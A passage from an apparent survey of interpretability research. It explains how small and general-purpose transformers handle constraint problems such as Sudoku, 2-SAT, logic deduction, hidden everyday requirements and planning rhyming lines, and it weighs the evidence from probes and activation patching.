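| Digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Column 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
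| Middle box | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For each digit, three signals show whether it appears in the cell's row, column and box, and the digit's total is the number of these that contain it. A digit can go in an empty cell only if its total is 0, so a probe can find the candidates by adding the three signals and applying a threshold. In this example, the only candidate is 5. The same signals don't reveal which digit a filled cell holds, because that digit always has a total of 3, and so does any other digit that appears in the cell's row, column and box.

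The directions of the candidate probes fit this explanation. If each one is the sum of three perpendicular directions of equal length, for a row, a column and a box, then the probes for one digit in two different cells should have a cosine similarity of 1/3 when the cells share one of these groups and 2/3 when they share two. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured about 0.33 and 0.65 in layer 6, and close to zero for cells that share none. The cell-by-cell probes reached only 80% accuracy because they tested for information that the model doesn't store in that form, not because the model represents the board imprecisely.

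To test whether the model uses these signals, the researchers had it make its next placement on each of 300 boards. They then took the activations from before each placement and copied in the values from after it, along only the three directions for the new digit in its row, column and box. The patched activations marked the digit as already used, although the text had not changed. At layer 4, the patch lowered the placement's average logit from 16.8 to −7.9 and changed the model's top prediction in more than 99% of cases.

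A changed prediction alone is weak evidence. A board often allows several good moves, and the patch changed at least 95% of top predictions even in the earliest layers, before the stable representation appears. The new predictions in layers 3 and 4 are more informative, because about three quarters of them were legal placements on the original board. The researchers report no comparison with patches in random directions, which would show how much any patch of this size disrupts predictions.

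### How the model fills one cell

Many attention heads in the middle layers specialise in one box, or in three neighbouring rows or columns. They lower the logits of digits already present there and raise those of absent digits. In the example, a head in layer 4 that covers columns 4 to 6 lowers the logits of 2, 4 and 9, and a head in layer 6 that covers the middle box lowers those of 3, 6 and 8. If other heads do the same for row 5, they lower the logits of 1, 4 and 7, which leaves only 5.

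The researchers tested three such heads by replacing their outputs with an average over many puzzles. The logits of illegal placements rose by 0.9 to 1.7 in the region each head covers and fell slightly in a comparable region elsewhere. These effects are modest, probably in part because several heads can cover the same row, column or box.

Before the last MLP layer, the correct digit already had the highest logit of the nine digits for its cell in 98.8% of about 1.07 million naked singles. The model still has to select which cell to fill, and 91 neurons in the last MLP layer strongly influence this selection. Each neuron corresponds to one cell and fires when exactly one digit remains possible there. Ten cells have two such neurons, and the rest have one.

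A firing neuron raises the logits of all nine digits for its cell by almost the same amount. Suppose that in the example cell the digit 5 has a logit of 8 and the other eight digits have 2 each, while the best placement elsewhere has 10. If the neuron adds 11 to each logit for the cell, they become 19 and 13. The digit 5 still leads the other digits by 6, but it now also beats the placement elsewhere and has a probability of about 98%.

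The logits in this example are invented, but an increase of 11 is realistic. Kniazev and Fijalkow took 1,000 boards that each had two naked singles and disabled the neuron or neurons for the cell the model was about to fill. The logit of the correct placement fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit for the other naked single rose by 0.7. This is the strongest causal test in the study because the other naked single is a control on the same board.

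### Hidden singles, guesses and backtracking

The paper overstates its result by calling it an end-to-end account of how a transformer solves a combinatorial task. The circuit covers only naked singles, and even there the researchers don't explain how the first three layers build up the information about rows, columns and boxes, or how a head selects the positions it attends to.

They also identified the 91 neurons by when they fire and what they output, but did not trace the neurons' inputs. A neuron can't detect a naked single only by adding up the signals in the table. The totals add up to 9 although only eight digits are impossible, because 4 is counted twice, and another cell could reach the same sum with only seven impossible digits. Some component must correct for this double counting, but nobody has identified it.

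A hidden single occurs when, for example, 7 can go in only one cell of a box, but 2 and 8 have not been ruled out for that cell. The cell's neuron should not activate, because three digits are still candidates. To place the 7, the model has to compare all the empty cells of the box for one digit, instead of nine digits for one cell. Hidden singles are common in the training text, but the paper identifies no components that find them.

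The paper also does not explain how the model guesses. The model has to recognise that no forced placement remains anywhere on the board, write the marker for a guess, and choose a cell with few candidates. When a guess fails, the placements that followed from it are no longer valid, but their tokens remain in the text. The model must ignore those tokens while still using the placements made before the guess. When one guess is made inside another, the model also has to work out which one failed.

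In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on solver steps for problems such as 3-SAT and graph colouring. An ordinary program did the constraint propagation and wrote the current state into the text, so the model only had to choose the next guess or decide to backtrack. The right time to backtrack depends only on the current state, but the models sometimes made different decisions when they reached the same state by different routes. The decisions became identical when the researchers blocked attention to earlier steps. The Sudoku transformer also reads a growing record of past steps, so its backtracking may have the same weakness.

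The circuit for naked singles therefore explains only the simplest kind of propagation. Kniazev and Fijalkow don't use it to predict which 2.5% of puzzles the model gets wrong, and those errors may well come from the steps the circuit doesn't cover.

### A 2-SAT model that checks every assignment

Palumbo and colleagues tried out their axioms on a two-layer 2-SAT model. It is smaller than the Sudoku transformer, and the explanation of it covers its whole task. Given a formula with ten clauses and at most five variables, the model predicts whether the formula is satisfiable, and it is right on 99.76% of new formulas.

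The first layer parses the formula. It combines information from both terms of each clause at the second term's position, so ten positions represent the ten clauses. The second layer reads these positions and evaluates the formula under many assignments at once. Only 34 of its 512 MLP neurons noticeably affect the answer. Each fires for formulas that particular assignments satisfy, and a single strongly firing neuron is enough to make the model answer "satisfiable".

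For example, the clauses "x₁ or x₂", "x₁ or not x₂" and "not x₁ or x₂" are all true only when both variables are true, so a neuron for that assignment would fire. Adding "not x₁ or not x₂" rules out that assignment too, so no neuron should fire and the model should answer "unsatisfiable".

The model solves these formulas by enumeration. Following chains of implications is a much faster way to solve 2-SAT, but enumeration is enough here because five variables allow only 32 assignments. Twenty variables would allow more than a million, too many for 512 neurons to check this way. A model trained on formulas of that size would have to use a different method, even though the rules of the problem are the same.

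Many of the neurons respond to several assignments, and some fire less strongly when a certain assignment satisfies the formula. Palumbo and colleagues compared two interpretations of the model, a simpler one that leaves out this weaker firing and one that uses decision trees. The simpler one matched the model's internal state less well but matched the answers slightly better, with an error rate of at most 0.3% compared with 1.3%.

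When the researchers fed the predicted neuron states back into the model, they had to set the active neurons to an artificially high value. A lower value changed the model's answer for up to a quarter of formulas. The explanation is therefore more accurate about which neurons fire than about how strongly they fire.

### A path-finder that works backwards

Enumeration is only one of the strategies that small transformers learn. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a model with six layers and one attention head per layer to find paths in trees with 16 nodes. The prompt lists the connections in the tree, followed by the goal and the root, and the model writes the path from the root to the goal. It was correct for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

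Each step must follow a connection, and the path must end at the goal. Someone who starts at the root may have to choose between two branches, and the wrong one leads to a dead end. The model avoids this choice by working backward from the goal, since every node except the root has exactly one parent.

Suppose that A leads to B and C, C leads to D, and D leads to the goal, E. The first attention head stores the two ends of each connection together. The second uses the connection that ends in E to copy D to the position where the model will write its answer. The third then copies C, and the fourth copies A. Since the chain reached the starting point, A, from C, the first step of the path is C. With one step per layer after the first, six layers can cover a chain of up to five connections.

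If this account is right and the third head only passes on the node two steps above the goal, the model should perform just as well when that head's output is replaced with its output from any other tree with the same node in that position. Brinkmann and colleagues made such replacements for all six heads, and the model performed nearly as well as before on paths of up to five steps. On longer paths, the last two heads did not fit the account.

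For those longer paths, the model also uses the positions of tokens whose content it doesn't need, such as commas. At these positions it chains backwards from other nodes, and in the last layers it joins the resulting pieces, for example a path from A to C and a path from C to the goal. Replacing the activations at these positions had no effect on paths of up to four steps, very little effect on five-step paths, and a large effect on longer ones. An associative scan combines partial results in a similar way. The mechanism also shows one way a larger model could use filler text.

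The model also has a fallback for when its other methods haven't found the full path. Its last two heads raise the logits of nodes directly below the current one and lower those of dead ends, which gives it a reasonable guess.

One small model therefore combines an exact procedure, a parallel extension of it and a rule of thumb, and the length of the path affects which of them matters. The analysis covers only prompts that list the connections from the bottom of the tree to the top, although the model was also trained on shuffled lists. The researchers' preliminary observations suggest that it uses similar methods, with small variations, when the connections are listed in other orders.

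### Hierarchical reasoning models

Researchers may not find a neat mechanism even when a model is trained on a single problem. Hierarchical reasoning models (HRMs), which are not language models, are an example. An HRM takes in a whole grid, passes an internal state through the same layers repeatedly, and outputs a whole grid. It learns from puzzles and their solutions, without intermediate steps. The standard version has 27 million parameters and solves 55% of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme.

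Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, followed this model through its updates on individual puzzles. The error often stayed about the same for many updates and then suddenly dropped to zero. In many failures, the internal state settled on a wrong grid. In one example they examined closely, the number of broken rules would have had to rise slightly before falling to zero, which may be why the model had trouble leaving the wrong solution.

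The HRM even failed on some grids with just one empty cell. It had trained only on extremely hard puzzles and had not learned to keep a finished solution unchanged. Ren and Liu fixed this by adding easier versions of the training puzzles. They also ran the model on each puzzle several times with the digits relabelled, and used a vote across versions saved at different stages of training to choose the answer. Together, these changes raised its score to 96.9%.

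They conclude that the model is guessing rather than reasoning. The benefit of repeated attempts supports this description, but this kind of guessing is not backtracking search. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) instead describes gradual refinement, because the average number of wrong cells falls steadily over the updates. The two findings are compatible, because the average would still fall smoothly if the error dropped suddenly but at a different time in each puzzle.

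Rodrigues and Kang also tested whether the HRM uses the information probes can read. Linear probes detected with about 88% accuracy whether a cell broke a row, column or box constraint. But removing the directions the probes had found disturbed the model no more than removing random directions did. The researchers then broke the activations into a larger set of features. Removing the 50 most active features lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for 50 random ones. The information the model uses seems to be spread widely across its internal state.

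*Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026) examines distance on the grid instead, and describes a shift from influence between nearby cells to influence across the whole grid. None of these studies gives a step-by-step account like the one for naked singles.

By contrast, patching the Sudoku transformer along its probe directions changed nearly every prediction. But Rodrigues and Kang removed directions, whereas Kniazev and Fijalkow copied in values that marked a particular digit as used. The models also had different training data, a solver's steps for the transformer and only finished grids for the HRM. Step-by-step training may lead to steps that researchers can recognise, but these studies don't isolate its effect.

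### What carries over to general-purpose models

These models show that a transformer can learn constraint propagation, enumeration or backward chaining by predicting the next token. A general-purpose model could therefore contain similar mechanisms, but assuming that it does is risky because it was not trained under the conditions that made the small models easy to explain.

Researchers know exactly what the small models trained on. They can generate as many new puzzles as they like and label every intermediate fact, such as whether row 5 contains a 4. The Sudoku transformer has only 64 attention heads and about 27,600 MLP neurons, and it can have a neuron dedicated to each cell because it only solves Sudokus. In a model that also translates and writes code, the same function may be spread over neurons with many other uses.

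The fixed format also helps, because every placement is a single token in the Sudoku transformer. A general-purpose model may receive the grid as rows of digits, a list of coordinates or a description in words, and must first work out which cell each digit belongs to. A circuit that starts from ready-made placements does not include this step.

A model that can read ordinary language may still fail to carry a mechanism over from one format to another. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) added a loop to a language model and trained it to follow chains of references written in symbols. The researchers then rewrote the task as simple sentences about people handing a token to one another. A version with a small set of added parameters and no practice on sentences answered 16% of these questions correctly, while a more extensively trained version that had practised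 on sentences answered 86%. The versions differ in more than their practice, but the researchers report little transfer without it at either size.

Training on a single problem may also create a mechanism that broad training would not. The solver in Kniazev and Fijalkow's study always writes down every naked single before it tries anything else, so a model must identify the naked singles to predict its next move. The 91 neurons detect exactly these cells, and may therefore reflect this solver's procedure as much as the logic of Sudoku. A general-purpose model learns from many people who solve puzzles in different ways, and from finished grids without any explanation. Shah and colleagues turned a model that solved puzzles poorly into one that solved them well by changing the order of the cells in the training solutions, which shows how much the order of steps in the training data can matter.

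The small models are therefore most useful as a source of hypotheses about larger ones. The Sudoku transformer is a reason to look for information about rows, columns and boxes when probes for single cells fail. The path-finder is a reason to check positions that seem to contain nothing important, and to test short and long chains separately. Researchers can check such hypotheses directly by explaining a small model and then looking for the same parts in larger ones. One group did this by comparing a three-layer logic model with the general-purpose models Gemma and Mistral.

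## Logic and hidden requirements in general-purpose models

*A Implies B* (Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison using a logic problem with five true-or-false variables. In one version, the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and A is true, B is false and D is true. The model has to find the truth value of C, so the rule about D and E is a distraction. Its reply must be a short proof that cites the relevant fact, the rule and the conclusion: "A is true. A or B implies C; C True."

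Solving this takes constraint propagation but no guessing. Because A is true, the rule excludes "false" for C and leaves only "true". If D were false, "D implies E" would exclude neither value of E, and the right answer for E would be "undetermined".

The general-purpose models were Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B, whose names give their sizes in billions of parameters. Hong and colleagues put a few solved examples in the prompt instead of training the models on the problem, using six examples for Mistral-7B and four for Gemma-2-9B. On problems with "or", Mistral-7B wrote a correct proof about 70% of the time and Gemma-2-9B about 83%. Gemma-2-27B reached 86% on problems that also included "and".

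Mistral-7B's score is less impressive than it looks, because a model that finds the right rule and then cites A or B at random can still start an acceptable proof up to 75% of the time. The choice matters only when one of them is true and the other false, which happens in half of the cases if all four combinations of truth values are equally common. The scores therefore can't show that a model takes the truth values into account, but interventions inside the model can.

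When the models got an "or" question wrong, their first token was already wrong, so Hong and colleagues concentrated on that token. It names the fact to cite, and the model produces it immediately, before writing any of the proof.

### Four kinds of attention head in Gemma-2-9B

The interventions target the query, key and value vectors that each attention head computes at every position. The weight a head gives to an earlier position depends on how well the current position's query vector matches the earlier position's key vector. The value vector holds the content that the head copies. Patching these vectors separately shows whether a change in the prompt affects where a head copies from or what it copies.

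Hong and colleagues mainly used pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they ask about C or E, which changes the correct first token from A to D. Only a few attention heads had a large effect on the answer, and the researchers sorted them into four kinds by role.

| Kind of head | Number | Where the attention of a typical head goes |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | 4 | From the variable in the question to the end of the matching rule (over 85%) |
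| Rule-moving | 3 | From the last position in the prompt to the variable in the question (about 50%) |
| Fact-processing | 4 | From the last position to the sentence with the relevant fact (about 60%) |
| Decision | 2 | From the last position to the letter that starts the correct answer (about 80%) |

Patching the query vectors of the rule-locating heads had a large effect, so where these heads attend depends on the question. The researchers then swapped the order of the two rules, which leaves the correct answer unchanged. If these heads locate the rule, inserting their key vectors from the swapped prompt should make them pick out the wrong rule. The model's preference for the correct answer fell, and patching these heads had the largest effects. This is good evidence that the heads locate the rule, because the researchers could predict a specific mistake.

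For the rule-moving heads, by contrast, patching the value vectors had an effect, but patching the query or key vectors did not. These heads attend to the same place whatever the question, and only the content they copy changes. This copying carries information about the rule to the last position, where the answer begins.

To test the fact-processing heads, the researchers swapped the truth values of A and B, so that the proof should start with B. Patching the key vectors in the facts had the largest effect on the answer in a few heads, including one of the four in the table. Another head with a strong effect was not among the 13, and a further head outside the circuit seemed to pass on truth values. The list of 13 is therefore probably incomplete for this step.

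The decision heads put most of their attention on the letter that the model then writes. Mistral-7B has the same four kinds of heads. After exchanging the truth values there, Hong and colleagues found that patching the decision heads' query vectors changed the answer, but patching their key vectors in the facts did not. The decision heads apparently use information that earlier heads have moved to the last position, rather than reading the truth values directly.

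### What the 13 heads explain

The researchers next tested whether the 13 heads are sufficient. They ran Gemma-2-9B on the normal prompt but froze all other heads at their activations from the prompt with the other question. In the table, 1 means the model prefers the correct answer as strongly as usual, and −1 means it prefers the answer to the other question just as strongly.

| Heads that run normally | Preference for the correct answer |
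|---|---|
| None | −1.00 |
| All 13 | 0.94 |
| All except rule-locating | −0.97 |
| All except rule-moving | −0.40 |
| All except fact-processing | 0.17 |
| All except decision | −1.11 |

The 13 heads restore nearly all of the preference, and each kind of head is necessary. However, the researchers did not freeze the MLP layers. The two prompts are also identical up to the question, so the test can't show how the model processes the rules and facts before that point.

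The score of 0.94 also comes from comparing A with D, which belong to different rules. A circuit that raised the logits of A and B equally would score just as well, so the test mainly shows that the heads find the right rule. The evidence that they handle "or" correctly comes from swapping truth values, which pointed to some heads outside the circuit.

Hong and colleagues call the models' reasoning lazy because the circuit becomes active only after the question. The minimal pairs alone can't establish this, since any deduction the model made earlier would be the same in both runs. Exchanging the truth values gives better evidence, because it shows that late heads read them directly from the facts.

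Gemma-2-27B has the same four kinds of head, although the researchers examined it less thoroughly. Some of its fact-processing heads affect the output directly instead of going through decision heads. It also has heads that attend to the words "and" and "or". If A is true and B is false, changing "or" to "and" means the proof must cite B instead of A. These heads strongly influenced that switch.

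### A small model trained for the task

Hong and colleagues' three-layer model has three attention heads per layer and no MLP layers. They trained it on two million problems with reasoning chains one step longer than those in the other experiments. It wrote the whole proof correctly in every test, so it was more accurate than any of the general-purpose models.

The model's method depends on which chain the question is about. At the variable in the question, layer 2 produces a signal that points one way for the simple chain and the opposite way for the chain with "and" or "or". When the researchers subtracted the average signal for the simple chain, the model consistently started the proof for the other chain. Adding the signal switched the attention in layer 3 as expected, but in more than 90% of cases the model did not name the correct starting fact of the simple chain.

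For a question about the simple chain, a linear probe could read the answer from layer 2 with over 97% accuracy, and layer 3 mostly passed it on. For a question about the other chain, the first two layers only favoured variables with a suitable truth value (true for "or", false for "and"). Layer 3 then seems to match these with the variables at the start of the chain, but the researchers did not fully confirm this step.

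In the small model, finding the rule and processing the facts overlap, while Gemma-2-9B uses separate groups of attention heads for them. An explanation of the small model would therefore have been a poor guide to the larger one. The comparison doesn't show why they differ, because the small model, besides being smaller, lacks MLP layers and solves longer problems.

The general-purpose models studied date from 2023 and 2024, and the results cover one token of a short proof. Once a model has found the rule, the problem requires one deduction and no search.

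### Harder logic problems

Two studies from 2026 extend this work. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on one- and two-step problems involving 11 kinds of logical rule. A typical prompt states that A is true and B is false, defines C as "not A or not B", and asks for C. The models, two versions of Qwen3 plus Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, had to answer "True" or "False" immediately.

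The researchers analysed only minimal pairs in which a model got both prompts right. With the facts placed first, these made up about 75% of pairs for Qwen3 but only 38% for Llama and 35% for Mistral. Guessing would get both prompts right in 25% of pairs, so Llama and Mistral may have got many of the analysed pairs right by chance.

In all four models, the facts mattered most in early layers, the logical expression in middle layers and the question in late layers. Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because information from the facts has to reach the last position in any model that answers correctly. But the order across layers stayed the same when the expression came before the facts in the prompt, so it doesn't simply follow the order of the text.

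Chen and colleagues also found heads that attend from the expression or the question back to the truth values. Disabling the 64 strongest in Qwen3-14B lowered the probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong one by 0.74, while disabling 64 heads without an identified role changed it by only 0.04. The roles were less distinct in the other model families. In Llama, disabling eight heads of any kind lowered accuracy to about the same level, and disabling heads without an identified role also made Mistral much less accurate.

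*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) examines written reasoning on problems with 8 to 18 rules and facts. At each step, the model chooses a known fact, decides whether to add another, and then chooses a rule to apply. Across four models, measured confidence was lowest at these decisions. Even choosing a fact involves several conditions at once, because the fact must already be proved, fit a usable rule and follow the order of steps in the solved examples.

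To find the heads responsible, the researchers gave five models pairs of prompts that call for different choices. For each decision, they ran the model on one prompt but replaced the activations of about 3% of its heads with those from the other. This restored nearly all of the difference between the two runs for choosing facts and rules, and 60–85% for deciding whether to add another fact. The heads that read facts and rules from the prompt were in earlier layers. Making the same replacement in the most important of these usually restored much less, probably because many others carry the same information.

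When Nguyen and colleagues disabled the main heads for all three decisions, also about 3% of the total, the share of correct steps fell to nearly zero. Disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers did far less damage. The models still formatted their proofs correctly, but the content was wrong. Accuracy also fell on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so these heads don't serve logic alone. The researchers disabled heads by setting their output to zero, which can also harm a model in ways unrelated to what the heads normally do.

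The study also looked for heads that follow the search order in the solved examples. In some examples, the search covered all facts at one level before going deeper, while in others it followed one line of deduction as far as possible. Certain heads responded to this difference, but their effects were weaker and varied between models. Of the study's results, these bear most directly on how a model selects its next step. Neither study includes problems that require withdrawing a guess, so both leave backtracking unexplained.

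### Attention to stated constraints

Before these circuit studies, *Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea of constraints to general-purpose models by treating factual questions as constraint problems. A request for a film by a certain director that won a certain award has two constraints, and an answer is correct only if it meets both. Other questions asked for a word with a given first and last letter, or for a Nobel laureate born in a given city. The study used over 40,000 prompts and three Llama-2 models.

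The models were more often right when they paid more attention to the words that state a constraint, such as the director's name. The researchers turned this into a predictor called SAT Probe, which has the same form as a linear probe:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·A + b))).

Here A contains the attention weights from the last position to the constraint's words, for every head in every layer. The researchers fitted w and b to answers marked right or wrong, and p is the estimated probability that the answer meets the constraint. For a question with several constraints, they multiply the probabilities.

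SAT Probe predicted errors about as well as the model's own confidence in its answer, though often slightly worse, and combining the two usually worked best. Unlike confidence, SAT Probe can indicate which constraint the answer is likely to break. In the two smaller models, it could also detect likely failures early, using attention from only some of the layers, with no loss of accuracy on average. This halved the computing time on those questions for most datasets.

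The researchers did not change the attention to see whether the answers improved, so weak attention may be a symptom of failure rather than a cause. Attention also predicted how well known a person was, and models make more errors about obscure people. A model that knows little about a director may both attend less to the name and answer wrongly. In the seating puzzle, strong attention to the clue about Anna would be equally ambiguous, because the opposite-end rule also relies on that clue.

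### Requirements that nobody states

SAT Probe only works if the prompt contains words that state each constraint, but everyday questions often omit the constraint that decides the answer. Suppose someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They should drive because the car has to be there, though the short distance suggests walking. The choice has one variable with two values, and the model must supply the constraint itself.

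Many models miss hidden physical requirements. In *BrainBench* (2026), a collection of brainteasers, models averaged 40% on questions with such requirements. The study concludes that models know a car must be at the car wash to be washed but fail to activate this knowledge. It infers this from the models' answers, without measuring anything inside the models.

*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) looked for internal evidence and tested 14 models on four versions of each of 100 everyday scenarios. The original version leaves the requirement unstated. The second changes the situation so that the requirement no longer applies, for example because the car is already at the car wash. The third adds a sentence stating the requirement, and the fourth adds an irrelevant sentence of similar length. The table shows the accuracy of three of the models.

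| Version of the prompt | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 76.5% | 88.6% |
| Requirement removed | 76.5% | 86.8% | 60.4% |
| Requirement stated | 94.4% | 94.1% | 92.3% |
| Irrelevant sentence added | 69.4% | 69.4% | 83.3% |

Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6, were at least 10 points more accurate on the original version than on the one without the requirement. They often gave the cautious answer even when the requirement was absent, so a correct "drive" from such a model is weak evidence that it inferred the requirement. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B were more accurate without the requirement, and the other five models did about equally well on both versions. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly found that hidden requirements shift models' decisions but don't determine them, and that ordinary accuracy overstated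 the performance of all ten models they tested.

Stating the requirement helped much more than adding an irrelevant sentence. The models can therefore use the requirement when it is stated, but it is less clear whether they had inferred it from the original prompt.

### Probing and patching the hidden requirement

Li, Krishnan and Padman trained linear probes on two models with public parameters, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. The probes used the vector at the last position of the prompt to distinguish original prompts from those without the requirement. Their best accuracy on unseen scenarios was 94.5% for Qwen3-14B, at layer 27, and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, at layer 20. However, the strength of the probe's signal correlated only weakly with the models' preference for the correct answer.

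The researchers then used activation patching. They took the vector at the last position from the prompt that states the requirement and inserted it at the same layer while the model ran on another version of the scenario. They measured the difference, in nats (natural-log units), between the log-probabilities of the correct answer and the tempting wrong one. Each additional nat multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by e, about 2.7.

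| Model and prompt | Gap before patching | Gap after patching | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, original | 1.40 | 7.78 | +6.38 |
| Qwen3-14B, requirement removed | 1.66 | 0.82 | −0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, original | 0.49 | 0.42 | −0.07 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, requirement removed | 0.05 | 0.07 | +0.03 |

The correct answer is about 4 times as probable as the wrong one at a gap of 1.40 nats, and about 2,400 times as probable at 7.78 nats. The same intervention had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-20B. Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that both models represent the requirement, but that in GPT-OSS-20B it does not reach the part of the computation that determines the answer. They call this a routing problem, and none of the prompting remedies they tried fixed it.

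### Do the models know the requirement?

A model can encode the general fact that car washes need cars without inferring that this matters for the question it was asked. The claim that models know the constraint but don't use it requires that they make this inference, and the probes are weak evidence that they do. The two versions of a scenario differ in wording, so the probes may only detect phrases that signal the change, such as "already", and these phrases can recur in new scenarios.

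The accuracy at different layers adds to this doubt. In GPT-OSS-20B, it was 82% at layer 2 and 87.5% at layer 4, and it barely rose after that. A classifier can detect a difference in wording almost immediately, but an inference about the purpose of a trip would probably need more layers. In Qwen3-14B, accuracy rose more slowly, from 80% at layer 3 to 94.5% at layer 27, so the later gain may reflect some inference. The researchers don't report results for a classifier that sees only the words of the prompts, which would show how much of the accuracy requires no inference.

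The weak correlation with the models' preferences is also ambiguous. The models may ignore a requirement they have inferred, or the probe may detect wording that has little to do with the decision. Patching can't settle this because it replaced the whole vector, not just the part the probe reads.

For Qwen3-14B, the large effect shows that the inserted vector carried relevant information. By layer 27, about two thirds of the way through the model, that information could have been the finished answer "drive" rather than the requirement. But a copied "drive" should have pushed the model strongly towards the wrong answer on prompts without the requirement, and the gap there fell by only 0.84 nats, which counts against this explanation. Later layers evidently still used the rest of the prompt.

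The researchers report only the change in the average gap on the original prompts, so it is also unclear how many wrong answers the patch corrected. That average already favoured the correct answer before patching, so much of the increase could come from scenarios that the model already got right.

The failed patch in GPT-OSS-20B is even harder to interpret, because the study doesn't report the gap for the prompt that states the requirement. If that gap is also close to 0.49 nats at this position, the inserted vector didn't encode a stronger preference that the patch could transfer. This is plausible because GPT-OSS-20B normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the patching experiment measured its preference before it had written anything. The accuracy figures, by contrast, come from its full responses.

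The patch could also have missed the route through which the requirement affects the answer. The remaining layers can still read the unchanged vectors at all earlier positions, and those vectors may outweigh the one the researchers replaced. Chen and colleagues found that the facts in a logic problem can influence the answer directly even in late layers, and Nguyen and colleagues found that many heads carry the same information from the prompt. The choice of layer was also somewhat arbitrary, since the probe was just as accurate at layer 7 as at layer 20.

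Li, Krishnan and Padman acknowledge that patching several layers might succeed where patching a single layer failed. They also mention tests at other layers and positions but give no results. Until such results are available, failing to infer the requirement and failing to use it explain GPT-OSS-20B's mistakes equally well.

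## Rhyme as a constraint on words not yet written

The first line of a rhyming couplet determines how the second must end, but the model has to write half a dozen other words before it gets there. In the logic problems and everyday scenarios, by contrast, the condition that decides the answer usually applies to the next thing the model writes.

Writing the second line of a rhyming couplet is a small constraint problem. The variable is the line's last word, which must rhyme with the end of the first line, make sense in the poem and fit the words before it. The rhyme is fixed once the first line ends, but each word the model adds changes which endings fit. If the first line ends with "grab it", many words could still end the second line after "His hunger was". But after "His hunger was like a starving", the next word should name something that can starve, and few such words rhyme with "grab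 it". A model can't erase what it has written, so a poorly chosen word in the middle of the line may leave no good ending.

A model could improvise, writing a plausible line and choosing a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. Or it could plan, choosing a possible last word first and writing towards it.

### Rabbit, habit and green

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the difference inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

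When the researchers traced the word "rabbit" back through an attribution graph, they found important features on the newline token, before the second line had begun. They had expected the model to improvise. Features for the final sound of "grab it" activated features for two words that fit it, "rabbit" and "habit", and these promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line. In constraint-problem terms, the model had already narrowed the domain of the last word to a few candidates.

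Interventions supported this reading. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". A second graph, traced back from the word "like", showed that the earlier words changed because the "rabbit" feature promotes features for comparisons. A comparison is a natural way to bring a rabbit into a line about hunger.

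The researchers also tested where the plan matters. One token at a time, they suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and injected one for "green", found in another poem. The last word changed only when they intervened at the newline. They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line ending in "gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." In one of the published examples, injecting "rabbit" produced a line ending in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

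The injections are good evidence that the model can write a line towards a given word, but since "green" doesn't rhyme with "light", they don't show how it finds a word that rhymes. The evidence for that step comes mainly from the graph of the carrot couplet. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed some of these features, or the model may not always plan. They also report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the couplet shows that the model can plan a rhyme, but not that it usually does.

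*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers used the method that turns activations into sentences, and at the newline the sentences mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", turned the edited text back into an activation, and steered the model towards it. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although neither rhymes with "grab it". The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about a mouse "in a house of a cat".

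### Forward and backward planning

These experiments test for forward and backward planning. In forward planning, the model represents a property of a future word, such as its sound, before reaching it. In backward planning, that representation shapes the words leading up to the future word. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) counts planning as successful only if the early representation influences the final word and the words in between make that word more likely. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets nearly the same two conditions and requires causal tests for both.

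A model can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose it writes this couplet:

The old man rested by the tree,
And thought about what he could see.

Researchers now change the activations at the end of the first line to indicate a rhyme with "night". If the second line becomes "And thought about what he could write", the early representation has determined the last word, so the model has planned forward. But the six words before it are unchanged, so the line shows no sign of backward planning. If the line becomes "And waited for the morning light", the model passes both tests, because a reader who saw only "And waited for the morning" might well guess "light".

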